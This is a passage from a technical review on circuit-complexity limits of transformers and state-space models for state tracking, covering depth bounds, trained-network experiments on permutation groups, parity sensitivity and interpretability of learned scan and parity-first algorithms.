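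Constant depth can still be large. With four states, |Q|² log₂ |Q| is 32, even without the constant factor that the theorem leaves out, while a scan of 100 symbols takes seven rounds. The guaranteed width is much larger, doubly exponential in the number of states. Part of the width also grows in proportion to T, because the feed-forward network has to store the remainder for every count that might occur. These are general guarantees, and individual machines can need much less depth and width. The three-cup game, for example, needs only a parity and a signed sum.

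The walk on a line also needs few layers. The symbols mean "one step left if possible" and "one step right if possible", so the order matters whenever the walker is near a wall. A network can find the last time the walker was at a wall and then count the steps in each direction since. Liu and colleagues do this in two layers with max-pooling, an operation that selects the largest of several values. Without max-pooling, the feed-forward part has to be wider or deeper.

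The fourth theorem follows from Barrington's and applies to transformers with log precision and width polynomial in T. It rules out only constant depth, so a network whose depth grew much more slowly than log T would not contradict it.

### One set of weights for every length

Liu and colleagues' scan needs different weights for each input length. Their construction also leaves out residual connections, which add each layer's results to the existing vectors, and relies on unusual position encodings. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, removed all three restrictions. On an input of length n, their transformer runs the same block of eight layers log₂ n times, rounded up, and then runs nine final layers. With one set of weights, it recognises a given regular language at every length.

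The network uses much of each block to work out which positions merge in the current round, by dividing position numbers and computing remainders. If each round can have its own weights, those weights can encode the merging pattern, and the total falls to 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers. For 100 symbols, that is 33 layers instead of 65.

This formula also guarantees that, for any given regular language, a network of ordinary depth has weights that recognise it up to a certain string length. The guarantee covers strings of up to 64 symbols with 32 layers and 262,144 with 80 layers. Merrill and Sabharwal quote 107 and 440,000 because they leave out the rounding. A 32-layer network might still handle longer strings by some other method.

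They prove a similar result for graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a network of links contains a route from one point to another. This problem is at least as hard as the five-cup game. The method repeatedly doubles the length of the routes it covers. For example, j can be reached from i in at most eight links exactly when some midpoint k can be reached from i in at most four links and j can be reached from k in at most four. The transformer checks all midpoints at once, using one blank padding token for every triple (i, k, j). Each doubling takes two layers, and the total for n points is 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 layers.

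By this count, 32 layers are enough for a graph with 128 points, and 80 layers are enough for one with about two billion. Padding is a much tighter limit, since the smaller graph needs about two million blank tokens and the larger would need about 10^28.

Extra width is a poor substitute for extra depth. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a fixed-depth transformer stays in TC0 even if its width grows polynomially with the input length. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, find that a simpler architecture, a two-layer feed-forward network that receives all k group elements at once, needs a hidden width exponential in k to learn their product perfectly. A deeper network that composes adjacent pairs needs only about log k layers.

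### What depth and width bought in training

Merrill and Sabharwal also measured how far trained transformers could track products in A5, the group of even permutations of five objects. They trained the models on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 elements to give the running product at every position. They varied depth from 6 to 24 layers at width 512, and width from 128 to 1,024 at 6 layers. For each size, they recorded the last position at which the best run was at least 95% accurate.

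The results lie close to two simple curves. With d layers and width 512, the trackable length n satisfies d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8. With six layers and width w, it satisfies n = 7.2 log₂ w − 41.7. The fits have r² values of 0.93 and 0.98, where 1 would be perfect. Putting some of the tested sizes into the formulas gives these lengths:

| Layers, at width 512 | Trackable length | Width, at 6 layers | Trackable length |
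|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 23 | 128 | 9 |
| 12 | 55 | 256 | 16 |
| 18 | 132 | 512 | 23 |
| 24 | 313 | 1,024 | 30 |

Adding about five layers doubles the sequence length a network can track, while doubling the width adds only seven elements. To track 100 elements, a network of width 512 would need about 16 layers. A six-layer network would need a width of about 840,000, if the curve holds that far beyond the tested range.

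This growth is too fast for a method that handles a fixed number of elements per layer. With such a method, 24 layers would track about four times as many elements as six layers, which is 93 rather than 313. Merrill and Sabharwal also note that the slope of 4.8 layers per doubling is close to the slope of 4 in their construction, and conclude that the networks learned something of comparable depth. The slope is weaker evidence of which algorithm the networks learned. At 64 elements the curve gives 13 layers, while the construction needs 29. The data also cover fewer than four doublings of length, and 95% accuracy on random sequences is a looser standard than exact recognition.

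### Three groups with 60 elements

In an earlier experiment, from 2024, Merrill and colleagues tried to test the boundary between TC0 and NC1 more directly. They chose three groups with 60 elements each, so that the number of possible answers would be the same. Z60 (addition modulo 60) is commutative, A4 × Z5 is non-commutative but solvable, and A5 is non-solvable.

They compared transformers with recurrent networks and state-space models. A recurrent network reads the tokens in order and updates a state vector at each one. In a state-space model, this update is linear:

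h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t,

where h_t is the state and x_t the input at step t. Linear updates compose associatively, so a scan can compute all the states in parallel during training. In the model S4, the matrix A_t is the same at every step. In Mamba, it depends on the input but is diagonal, so it rescales each entry of the state separately. Merrill and colleagues proved that both models are in TC0 at log precision, despite their step-by-step form. They also built a variant called IDS4, in which A_t is a full matrix that depends on the input. A single layer of IDS4 can represent any finite-state machine.

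The experiment measured the smallest number of layers, from one to four, that each model needed to get more than 90% of the test sequences entirely right at each length up to about 20. The recurrent network and IDS4 needed only one layer for all three groups at every length. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers for longer sequences of A5 elements, as the theory predicts. The same happened with A4 × Z5, although a circuit of constant depth can solve that problem.

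So the experiment did not separate the effect of the TC0 bound from other difficulties. Merrill and colleagues suggested two explanations for the A4 × Z5 result. These architectures may be unable to express a constant-depth solution, since each probably covers only part of TC0, or they may be able to express one but have trouble learning it. A simpler possibility is that the required number of layers levels off at, say, six, which would still look like steady growth on a plot that stops at four.

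Later work supports different explanations for different models. For transformers, the theorem on solvable machines already provides a constant-depth solution, though its width grows with the length. For Mamba, the problem is limited expressive power. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 proof by Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn that Mamba at fixed precision can't compute even parity for all input lengths, because the entries of its matrix are never negative.

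Shakerinava and colleagues then studied diagonal models whose entries may be complex numbers, which can rotate the state as well as rescale it. They proved that k layers can track exactly those groups that break down into a chain of k commutative parts. This result doesn't depend on any conjecture about circuits. A4 × Z5 breaks down into two such parts, so two layers are enough in principle.

When trained, however, two-layer models of this kind failed on S3 and A4, which also have two parts. Shakerinava and colleagues trained on sequences of up to 60 elements and tested on up to 1,000. None of their diagonal models stayed above 90% accuracy at length 100 or beyond on either group, while a one-layer recurrent network did up to length 1,000. The obstacle for the diagonal models was finding the solution, since one that started close to a hand-built solution for S3 learned the task and still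 worked on sequences at least four times as long as those in training.

In the same tests, the recurrent network failed to extrapolate on A5, although nothing in theory prevents it from solving that group with one layer. Its success in 2024 was on sequences of about 20 elements. More recently, in *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill and colleagues trained a model with seven billion parameters. Three quarters of its layers are linear recurrent layers, which can express state tracking that fixed-depth transformers cannot. *The Lagrangian Brain* (He and Wu, 2026) describes a network that runs until its state stops changing. After training on lengths of up to 40, it tracked permutations exactly at length 1,000.

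### Lower bounds from limited communication

Constructions and experiments show how many layers are enough. To show that fewer are not enough, some theorists treat attention as communication between positions. Each position can do a lot of computation on its own vector, but a layer can move only limited information from one position to another.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, compare transformers with a standard model of a data centre. The model has many machines, each with memory for a small part of the input. In each round, every machine performs any computation on the contents of its own memory, then exchanges messages that must fit into that memory. They prove that R + 1 transformer layers can simulate R rounds of such a protocol. Conversely, the machines can simulate L layers in a number of rounds proportional to L,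 so a transformer with very few layers would give a protocol with very few rounds. In this simulation, some machines hold the tokens, others each compute the attention score for one pair of tokens, and the rest pass the results on.

Computer scientists conjecture that some tasks have no fast protocol. In the usual example, the machines receive the links of a graph and must decide whether the links form one ring of N points or two rings of N/2. All known methods with this little memory per machine take about log N rounds.

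Sanford and colleagues use this conjecture to bound the depth needed for k-hop lookup. In the string baebcabebdea, the last letter is a. The previous a is followed by b, so one hop leads to that b. The most recent b before it is followed by c, so two hops lead to c. Each position can first find where one hop leads, then read the pointer stored there to get two hops, then four, and so on. Following k hops this way takes ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, where the brackets mean rounding down.

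Trained networks matched this count closely. Sanford and colleagues trained transformers with two to six layers on strings of 100 letters and up to 16 hops. Four layers were enough for 4 hops, five for 8 and six for 16. If the conjecture about rings holds, transformers can't solve the task with far fewer layers on long inputs unless they have a large width or many heads. When the number of hops k grows as a power of the input length, up to its square root, and width times number of heads stays well below k, the depth must be at least on the order of log k. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) extends this kind of result to a family of graph problems related to connectivity.

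Recurrence doesn't help with k-hop lookup. Sanford and colleagues prove that a recurrent network needs either k layers or a width of at least the order of N/k⁶ to do this task on an input of length N. A one-layer recurrent network can solve the cup game at any length because each move updates a small state. In k-hop lookup, however, the chain leads backwards through the text, and a small state can't hold everything that a later hop might need.

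The bound on k-hop lookup also doesn't apply to the cup game. If there are 10,000 moves and each machine has room for 100, then 100 machines can each compose 100 neighbouring moves in the first round, and a single machine can compose the 100 results in the second. The same method works whenever memory grows as a fixed power of the input length. The machines need little communication because the moves they need to combine are next to each other. The cup game is hard under the TC0 bound because that bound also limits the computation each position can do.

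Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a lower bound without relying on any unproven conjecture. Their task is to apply L functions in turn, each to the previous result. The prompt lists the functions as tables, starting with the one applied last. Most of the functions also take a second argument, which appears only at the end of the prompt. The positions that hold the tables come earlier and can't attend to these arguments, so they can't combine the functions in advance.

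The proof treats each block of the prompt as a player. In every layer, a player may question the players before it, which reply with messages of a limited number of bits. The earlier blocks are much longer than the later ones, so these messages leave out most of what the earlier blocks contain. At each layer, Chen and colleagues keep a large set of possible tables that all produce the same messages. After L layers, the last player still receives the same messages for tables that require different outputs, so the network must get some of them wrong.

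A small network with L + 1 layers can do the task, so the theorem separates L layers from L + 1, and both depths lie inside TC0. The theorem avoids the obstacle that Hahn described because it depends on each position attending only to earlier ones. If every position can attend to the whole input, about log L layers are enough.

At realistic sizes, the theorem excludes very little. It applies when the product of the number of heads, the dimension of each head and the number of bits per number is at most n^(2^(−4L)). For one layer and a million tokens, this limit is about 2.4. A layer with 32 heads of dimension 128 and 16-bit numbers has a product of 65,536, so the theorem would cover it only for inputs of at least 2^256 tokens. An earlier single-layer bound in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) is similarly restricted. It applies only when the functions have more possible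 inputs than the layer has parameters.

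## Using a bound to reject a proposed mechanism

An interpreter can use the TC0 bound to argue that a proposed mechanism can't be right. The argument has three premises:

1. The network fits the idealisation: it has a fixed number of layers and log precision, and it answers in one pass.
2. According to the mechanism hypothesis, the network computes a function f exactly, at every input length.
3. f is outside TC0.

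If the premises hold, the hypothesis is false, because premise 1 puts everything the network computes inside TC0. The premises need more care, especially the words "exactly, at every input length", which few interpreters would accept as a description of their claim.

### Passes, precision and the conjecture

Merrill and Sabharwal note that their setting excludes models that condition on their own earlier output, so a researcher first has to check whether the model generated intermediate tokens before answering. In one experiment in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, GPT-6 Luna ran at the lowest reasoning setting its provider accepts, and nobody asked it for a chain of thought. It still wrote a median of 3,431 reasoning tokens per document of 1,000 events, so the TC0 bound does not cover that run.

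*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that running a transformer a constant number of times, with shallow processing in between, is still a constant-depth threshold circuit. A model that gives a one-token answer and revises it twice therefore satisfies premise 1, but a model that writes one token per move does not.

For the five-cup game, premise 3 depends on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. We can avoid the conjecture by assuming that each number has a fixed number of bits and that the network rounds after every addition. Everything such a network computes is in AC0, and the five-cup game is provably outside AC0. If we write "swap the first two cups" for each 1 in a bit string and "do nothing" for each 0, the final row shows whether the number of 1s is odd, which AC0 circuits can't compute. But AC0 also excludes majority, which trained transformers compute well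 at moderate lengths, so this unconditional rejection is less safe.

### Exact answers at every length

A large enough lookup table can handle every input up to a fixed length, so a hypothesis that covers only lists of up to 50 moves can't conflict with the theorem. It could conflict only with a limit on size at that length, and the theorem doesn't give one. But someone who says that a network "composes the moves" usually expects it to keep doing so on longer lists, and the theorem does apply to that claim.

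Read literally, premise 2 also requires the network to get every list right. A network that gets 99% of lists right therefore violates it, and no theorem is needed to show this. A defender of the hypothesis will reply that the mechanism is correct and the errors are noise.

Whether this reply works depends on the task, because the bound is worst-case. It guarantees that a network fails on some inputs, but these may be rare. Suppose each entry in a list has an independent 50% chance of being a reset, a command that puts the cups back in the order ABCDE. Lists without resets are as hard as before, so the task remains NC1-complete. But the answer depends only on the moves since the last reset, and the probability that a long list has more than ten of these is 1 in 2,048. A network that composes the last ten moves is therefore right more than 99.9% of the time at every length, which is compatible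 with the bound.

The reply doesn't work for uniformly random reshuffles. A task's ceiling is the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on it. Miles and Viola (2013) showed that, if TC0 does not contain NC1, the ceiling for multiplying random lists of elements of A5 is the rate of blind guessing, 1 in 60, plus a negligible term. *Parallels Between Phase Transitions and Circuit Complexity?* (2019) proves something similar for a problem on trees. The labels at the leaves almost always determine the label at the root, but no TC0 algorithm finds it noticeably more often than by guessing, unless TC0 equals NC1. For S5, a circuit can do slightly better than blind guessing by working out whether the product is even or odd and guessing among the 60 elements of that parity. This raises its accuracy from 0.8% to 1.7%.

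So on random five-cup lists, premise 2 can be much weaker. If the conjecture holds, even a hypothesis that predicts only 5% accuracy at every length is false. But these results also describe the limit of long inputs, and the theorems don't specify how the length at which accuracy must drop depends on the circuit's depth and size.

### Serial steps, and failures with other causes

The TC0 bound applies to functions, and many algorithms can usually compute the same function. Suppose the hypothesis is that a network computes parity sequentially, by keeping a running bit and flipping it at every 1. The bound can't reject this hypothesis, because parity is in TC0. As with the stack for nested brackets, a researcher has to compare the number of serial steps the algorithm needs with the number of layers in the network.

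That count depends on the assumption that each layer performs at most one update. Each running value depends on the value at the previous position, and a position receives information from other positions only through attention, once per layer. A mechanism in which a layer takes in several inputs at once is a different hypothesis and needs a different count.

The bound also doesn't explain every failure on a task outside TC0. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* reports that Qwen3.5-0.8B-Base, without visible reasoning, gave the right state after one reshuffle of five items in 296 of 299 cases, but after two reshuffles in only 2 of 299, about as often as by guessing. A larger model, with 27 billion parameters, got 3 of 100 right after two reshuffles, and its answers typically just repeated the latest event. Composing two reshuffles takes a single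 lookup in a table of 14,400 entries, so the limit on depth can't explain these failures. The paper states that the asymptotic bound "does not establish the cause of errors on finite test inputs".

### Twelve layers and fifty moves

Consider a 12-layer transformer that reads 50 random reshuffles of five cups and names the final row in one pass. On new lists it is right 99% of the time. This is a realistic case, since Merrill and Sabharwal's 12-layer networks could track about 55 elements of A5. Four hypotheses about its mechanism fare very differently:

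| Mechanism hypothesis | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Running state, token by token | ruled out | 50 serial steps, 12 layers |
| Associative scan | ruled out only beyond some length | 6 rounds for 50 moves, more for longer lists |
| Constant-depth formula | open at 50 moves; ruled out for all lengths if TC0 ≠ NC1 | the five-cup game is NC1-complete |
| Memorised patterns | open | memorised pieces could be enough, memorised lists could not |

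A network that updated a running state token by token would get through only about the first dozen moves. The remaining moves are random, so the row at that point carries no information about the final row, and the network would do no better than guessing. To finish all 50 moves in 12 layers, it would have to apply five moves per layer. A lookup table for this would need one entry for each combination of a row and five moves, which comes to 120^6, or about 3 × 10^12. This rejection works at length 50 and doesn't depend on any conjecture.

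A scan of 50 moves fits in the network's 12 layers. If each round takes one layer, 12 layers can handle 4,096 moves, and if each round takes two, they can handle 64. Layers that merge larger groups would handle more. It is therefore plausible that the network uses a scan for 50 moves, but this is little evidence of what it does with 100,000.

A constant-depth formula using parity and a signed sum solves the three-cup game at any length. A constant-depth formula that did the same for five cups would put an NC1-complete problem inside TC0. A formula that is correct only up to 50 moves would not have this consequence. Any 12-layer network is, in a sense, such a formula, so the hypothesis has to describe the intermediate quantities to be testable.

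"Memorised patterns" could mean several things. The network can't have memorised whole lists, since there are about 10^104 of them and the test lists are new. It also can't be relying on only a few of the 50 random reshuffles, because if it ignores even one, all 120 final rows are equally likely given the rest. It might have memorised the products of many short stretches and learned to combine them, which is hard to distinguish from a scan. If the test lists were less random, cruder patterns could be enough to predict the final row.

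The easiest way to narrow this down is to measure accuracy on longer lists for networks of several depths. He and colleagues did this with small transformers on lists of 8 to 128 group elements. Without a chain of thought, accuracy stayed high up to a certain length and then collapsed, and that length grew with the number of layers. A formula that worked at every length would show no such collapse. Ideally, the researcher also trains on the longer lists, because a network that has never seen a position in training may fail there for reasons unrelated to depth.

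Probes can test the scan more directly. If the network uses the scan, a probe at the last position should be able to read the combined effect of moves 43 to 50 after three rounds. A running-state account does not predict that the network computes this effect, because it is a change to the row, not an arrangement the cups are ever in.

Li and colleagues describe a mixed candidate algorithm, in which the network computes the product's parity (whether it is even or odd) in a fixed number of layers and finds the rest with a scan. Circuit bounds apply equally to this algorithm and the ordinary scan, but measurements can distinguish them. Under the mixed algorithm, a probe for parity becomes fully accurate at some fixed layer while a probe for the whole state is still improving. The effect of patching also depends on whether the corrupted first move has the same parity as the original.

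A researcher could look for memorised pieces by keeping some of the 14,400 ordered pairs of neighbouring moves out of the training data, then checking whether errors are concentrated on test lists that contain those pairs.

### Parity: possible but hard to learn

Training may still be unlikely to find a mechanism that the bound permits. The standard example is parity, which is in TC0. Chiang and Cholak built a transformer that computes it, but their construction used position vectors that depend on the length of the input, and later constructions had other unrealistic features. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) removes most of these features with a four-layer transformer that uses softmax attention, needs no layer normalisation and also works when each position attends only to earlier ones. It also proves that one layer is never enough. A transformer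 of ordinary design can therefore represent parity, so the difficulty transformers have with it must arise in training.

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) uses sensitivity to explain why some functions are hard for transformers. A function's sensitivity at an input is the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone. Averaged over all inputs of n bits, sensitivity is n for parity, on the order of √n for majority, and 1 for a function that returns the first bit.

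Attention averages over n positions, so flipping one bit typically changes the vector at another position by only about 1/n. For the answer to change with every flip, something must magnify these tiny differences. Layer normalisation can do this, because it divides a vector by the spread of its entries, and a very small spread makes the result very large. Hahn and Rofin prove that

C · E[B²] ≥ s / √(n log n) − H/n,

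where s is the average sensitivity, B is the magnification over all layers, H is the number of heads, and C grows with the size of the weights. E denotes the average over all inputs. For majority, the right-hand side stays small. For parity it grows almost as fast as √n, so longer inputs require larger weights or more magnification.

A nearly zero spread requires the entries of a vector to be almost exactly equal. Small random changes to the weights make the entries less equal, which lowers the magnification and therefore the sensitivity. Hahn and Rofin's main theorem quantifies this for networks whose vectors have more than 12 times as many entries as the network has layers. If such a network computes parity, even tiny random changes to its weights alter its output on long inputs by about 1 in mean square, where the correct outputs are 1 and −1. The weights that compute parity are therefore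 isolated points with very steep loss around them, which makes them hard for gradient descent to find.

According to *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026), if a network computes parity by counting the 1s, its feed-forward part has to turn the count into an answer that flips with each additional 1. A function that oscillates this much has high curvature, which also makes the loss steeper.

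Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits. When the task was parity, the loss around the solution became steadily steeper as the inputs got longer. When the task was to compute the majority, the first bit or the mean, the loss was orders of magnitude flatter and hardly changed with length. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, the steepness rose sharply just as the loss fell to zero. Transformers can therefore learn parity at these lengths, but with difficulty. The theorem covers only networks without causal masking, in the limit of long inputs. It describes the loss around a solution, not the course of training.

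This also matters for the three-cup game, because its constant-depth solution requires the parity of the flips that precede each move. That mechanism is consistent with the TC0 bound, but an interpreter should still hesitate to attribute it to a network that handles long lists of moves.

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, took the sensitivity argument further. They prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely has, for all long enough inputs, some strings on which no single flip changes the answer. Parity has no such strings, so the weights that compute it at every length, with a fixed margin between yes and no, occupy zero volume in the space of all weights. (Kozachinskiy and colleagues' network needs no fixed margin, so the two results are compatible.)

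But the function that returns the first bit has no such strings either, because flipping that bit always changes the answer. The theorem therefore excludes it too, although transformers learn it reliably at moderate lengths. Real networks also add a small constant in layer normalisation to avoid dividing by zero. Kövér and colleagues show that, with this constant, no transformer can recognise a non-constant function with a fixed margin once the inputs are long enough. An interpreter who used this theorem in place of the TC0 bound in the three-premise argument would reject the hypothesis that a network reads the first token.

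### Brackets: more constructions, more candidates

Constructions suggest candidate mechanisms, which impossibility results can rule out. Yao and colleagues' two-layer network for nested brackets suggested the hypothesis that a head in the second layer attends to the last unclosed bracket, the one at the top of the stack. Some trained networks show this attention pattern. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that a good solution doesn't need this pattern.

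Wen and colleagues studied two-layer transformers that predict the next bracket, where the first layer supplies only the type and depth of each bracket. Inserting the same matched pair, such as "[]", into a string many times doesn't change which bracket must close next. But if each pair added even a small amount to the second layer's attention sum, enough copies would outweigh everything else, and after layer normalisation the network could no longer determine which bracket was still open. To be right at every length, the network must therefore make the contributions of matching brackets cancel, which the paper calls the balance condition. Conversely, the paper proves that any attention that meets this condition can solve the task, given suitable first-layer vectors and a large enough feed-forward part.

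Uniform attention, which gives every position the same weight, meets the condition. Suppose each opening bracket adds a vector for its type and depth, and its closing partner subtracts the same vector. On "([]", the vectors for the square brackets cancel, leaving only the vector for "(". The average therefore encodes the whole stack, and the feed-forward part can use it to determine that ")" is the only closing bracket allowed next. This computation can't be seen in the attention pattern, because every position has the same weight.

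The attention patterns of trained networks varied almost as much as the theorem allows. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer networks with one head on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and at most four levels of nesting. All the networks predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy. Across 40 random initialisations, the average squared difference between two networks' attention patterns was 2.20 with position encodings and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. Most of the patterns did not look like a stack. Networks with attention fixed to be uniform still reached more than 99% accuracy.

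These networks were much less accurate on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, so many of them had probably not learned an algorithm that works at all lengths. A training penalty that pushed them towards the balance condition improved their accuracy on long strings. The balance condition is a better target for interpretation than the attention pattern, because every network in this class that is correct at all lengths must satisfy it.

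Single weight matrices are no more reliable as evidence. Wen and colleagues prove that setting some weights to zero can turn a large random transformer into a close copy of either of two smaller transformers that compute different functions, while any one chosen matrix stays the same in both copies. Their conclusion applies to methods that examine one component at a time, but not to work that traces how a whole network produces its output.

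### Two views of asymptotic bounds

Merrill and Sabharwal are optimistic that circuit theory can help interpretability researchers, and they suggest threshold circuits as a good formalism for describing the mechanisms extracted from transformers. Li and colleagues used the theory as a source of candidate algorithms to test. As He and colleagues stress, their upper bounds hold for every transformer, however it was trained, because no training method can find weights that don't exist.

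Hahn and Rofin are more sceptical, arguing that existing theory makes some functions seem too easy for transformers and others too hard. Threshold circuits compute parity easily, so the TC0 bound does not predict that transformers struggle with it. Bounds on the influence of a single input bit do predict that difficulty, but they also predict difficulty with the first-bit function, which transformers learn easily. Hahn and Rofin want theorists to move from what transformers can express in principle to quantitative bounds and the shape of the loss landscape. Merrill and Sabharwal themselves say that extending their analysis to small n would help close the gap between theory and practice.

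The sceptics have the stronger case about what a particular network has learned. In the 12-layer example, counting layers was enough to reject the running state, and the random moves were enough to reject memorised lists and partial cues. The TC0 bound mattered only for the claim that one constant-depth formula works at every length. If TC0 and NC1 differ, the bound refutes that claim without further tests. A failure on a longer list would also refute it, but success at every length tested could not confirm it.

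## What transformers learn on permutation and automaton tasks

The circuit bounds allow a twelve-layer transformer to track 100 reshuffles in several ways, and only experiments can show which of them training produces. Li and colleagues ran the most detailed experiments. For each of S3 and S5, they generated a million different lists of 100 reshuffles and set a tenth aside for analysis. Their main model was Pythia-160M, a twelve-layer model already trained to predict ordinary text. They fine-tuned it for 20 passes over the data to output the arrangement after every reshuffle. They repeated the experiment with other sizes of Pythia and with GPT-2 models, some pretrained and some starting from random weights.

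### Four candidate algorithms

Li and colleagues derived the signatures of four algorithms. They used one probe for the whole state and another for its parity. The clean and corrupted lists used for patching again differ only in their first reshuffle.

| Algorithm | State probe | Parity probe | Patching positions up to t at layer l |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential simulation | improves by the same amount at every layer | follows the state probe or stays at chance | no effect if l is greater than t |
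| Constant-depth formula | perfect from some fixed layer | perfect from some fixed layer | restores the answer up to that layer, no effect deeper |
| Associative scan | improvement doubles at every layer | follows the state probe or stays at chance | no effect unless t is at least about 2^l |
| Parity first, then a scan | improvement doubles at every layer | perfect from an early layer | full effect in early layers, about half the effect deeper if t is at least about 2^l |

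The half effect in the last row occurs because the last position receives the parity of the whole list before the rest of the answer. After that, pasting clean activations into earlier positions can correct the rest of the answer but not the parity. The patch therefore restores the right arrangement if the clean and corrupted lists have the same parity, but otherwise the network outputs an arrangement of the wrong parity. Averaging over both kinds of pairs gives a middle region where the patch works only partially.

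### Two algorithms in the trained networks

The patching results fell into two clusters, one matching the scan and the other matching the algorithm that starts with parity. Probing classified every network the same way as patching, for both S3 and S5. Some pairs of training runs that differed only in the order of the data ended in different clusters.

The parity-first networks compute parity at around layers 3 to 5. In one S3 network, a probe at about the second layer gave the correct state a probability of one third. S3 has three even and three odd elements, so one third is the expected probability if the network has computed only the parity.

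These networks also have attention heads that attend mostly to odd reshuffles, which is useful because the parity of the result depends only on the number of odd reshuffles in the list. Li and colleagues scored each head by the share of list lengths at which it attended significantly more to odd reshuffles than to even ones. The top two heads scored 90% and 86% in a parity-first S3 network, and 84% and 81% in an S5 one. No head scored above 6% in the scan networks they examined.

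In the scan networks, the strongest attention links form a tree, with later layers connecting positions that are further apart. The tree has redundant and crossing links, and Li and colleagues suspect that several trees overlap, each used for the answer at a different position. Deleting activations shows a similar structure, since deleting any single position's activation damages the answer in the early layers, but only a few widely spaced positions matter in deeper layers.

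Li and colleagues stress that the signatures are necessary but not sufficient for identifying each algorithm. A real network may also use features of the input that none of the four idealised algorithms use. The evidence is still unusually strong for this field, because probes, patching, attention patterns and errors on longer lists all support the same division into two types.

### Half of the constant-depth formula

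For S3, a constant-depth formula in TC0 can compose the whole list by combining the parity of the flips with the signed sum of the turns. None of these networks seems to have learned this formula, and Li and colleagues found no network that used it to compose the whole list.

On S3, the parity-first networks seem to carry out the first half of the constant-depth formula and replace the second half with a scan. They compute parity in a fixed number of layers, which leaves three possible states. In their last layers, the six states form a triangular prism, with the even states at the corners of one triangle and the odd states at the corners of the other. Three edges connect the triangles, each joining an even state to an odd one, so a state's edge can take three values, like the signed sum.

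A scan of 100 moves takes seven rounds, which fit in a twelve-layer network, so training puts little pressure on the network to find a shallower method. The signed sum may also be hard to learn because it requires a separate parity for every move, and Hahn and Rofin's work on sensitivity explains why even one parity is difficult. These reasons don't prove that training can't find the full formula.

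Li and colleagues also found no step-by-step simulation. This is less surprising, because twelve layers that each processed one move could process only 12 of the 100 moves.

The TC0 bound therefore didn't predict which algorithm these networks would learn. S3 is inside TC0 and S5 is probably outside, but the networks learned the same two algorithms for both. *T^2MLR* (2026) calls the scan the shallowest solution to the S5 task that transformers are known to learn. It also states that transformers need on the order of log N layers for N moves. This goes beyond the conjecture, which implies only that constant depth isn't enough.

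### Steering the choice between the two

Which algorithm a model learned depended mainly on its architecture and starting weights, and little on its size. GPT-2 models split roughly evenly between the two algorithms, whether or not they were pretrained. Pythia models tended to learn the scan if they were pretrained and the parity-first algorithm if they started from random weights.

Li and colleagues could identify a network's algorithm early in training. Scan networks improved at parity and the full state together, while parity-first networks learned the parity of the entire list before they began to predict the correct state. The scan networks also converged faster and tended to end with a lower loss.

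An intermediate training task could change which algorithm a network learned. Li and colleagues first trained some networks to output only the parity of an S3 list, then switched to the full task. These networks learned the parity-first algorithm. This happened even with pretrained Pythia models, which would otherwise have learned the scan. Adding a loss term that favored encoding parity in an early layer had the same effect.

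To push networks towards the scan, one experiment trained them to predict the next token in artificial documents. The documents contained only S3 elements, and each had its own mixture of four "topics", in which certain elements were common. Networks that started from random weights always learned a scan after this training. Documents of uniformly random elements had no such effect, so the documents' statistical structure must have mattered, not just the extra training.

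Overall, the scan networks generalised better to longer lists than the parity-first networks. Every network was nearly perfect up to a length close to that of its training lists, and then its accuracy collapsed. Accuracy on the parity and on the state collapsed at the same length in scan networks, while in parity-first networks the parity stayed correct on longer lists than the state did.

Li and colleagues also found the difference at shorter lengths, in five GPT-2 networks trained on the first 10 moves of each list, then on 25, 50 and 100. After the second stage, all five were perfect on 25 moves, so testing only at that length would not have distinguished them. The two that learned a scan could already handle 50 moves, while the three parity-first networks could not.

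### How a network multiplies two reshuffles

Each round of a scan multiplies pairs of permutations. Several research teams have studied this step in isolation, using small networks with a single hidden layer that take two group elements and output their product. The TC0 bound does not constrain what a network can compute on inputs of length two, so researchers have had to settle their disagreements about this step by other means.

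*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed an account based on matrices. A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to composing the elements. For five cups, each reshuffle can be a 5 × 5 matrix of zeros and ones. Multiplying a vector by such a matrix reorders its five coordinates but doesn't change their sum, and it leaves the direction in which all five are equal fixed. Removing that direction leaves 4 × 4 matrices that can't be split any further, so they form an irreducible representation.

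In this account, the network first converts its inputs a and b into their matrices. The hidden layer then produces the matrix of the product ab, and the output layer compares it with every candidate answer c using the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In the 5 × 5 version, the trace is the number of cups that stay in place. Doing ab and then undoing c leaves all five cups in place if c is the right answer and at most three if it is wrong, so the right answer always has the highest score. For modular addition, the same scheme gives the sines and cosines that researchers had already found in trained networks.

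Stander and colleagues trained the same kind of network on S5 and S6 and reached a different conclusion in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023). They argued that each neuron works with cosets, the equal-sized blocks that a subgroup divides the group into. In S5, a typical block contains the 24 reshuffles that move the cup in position 1 to position 3.

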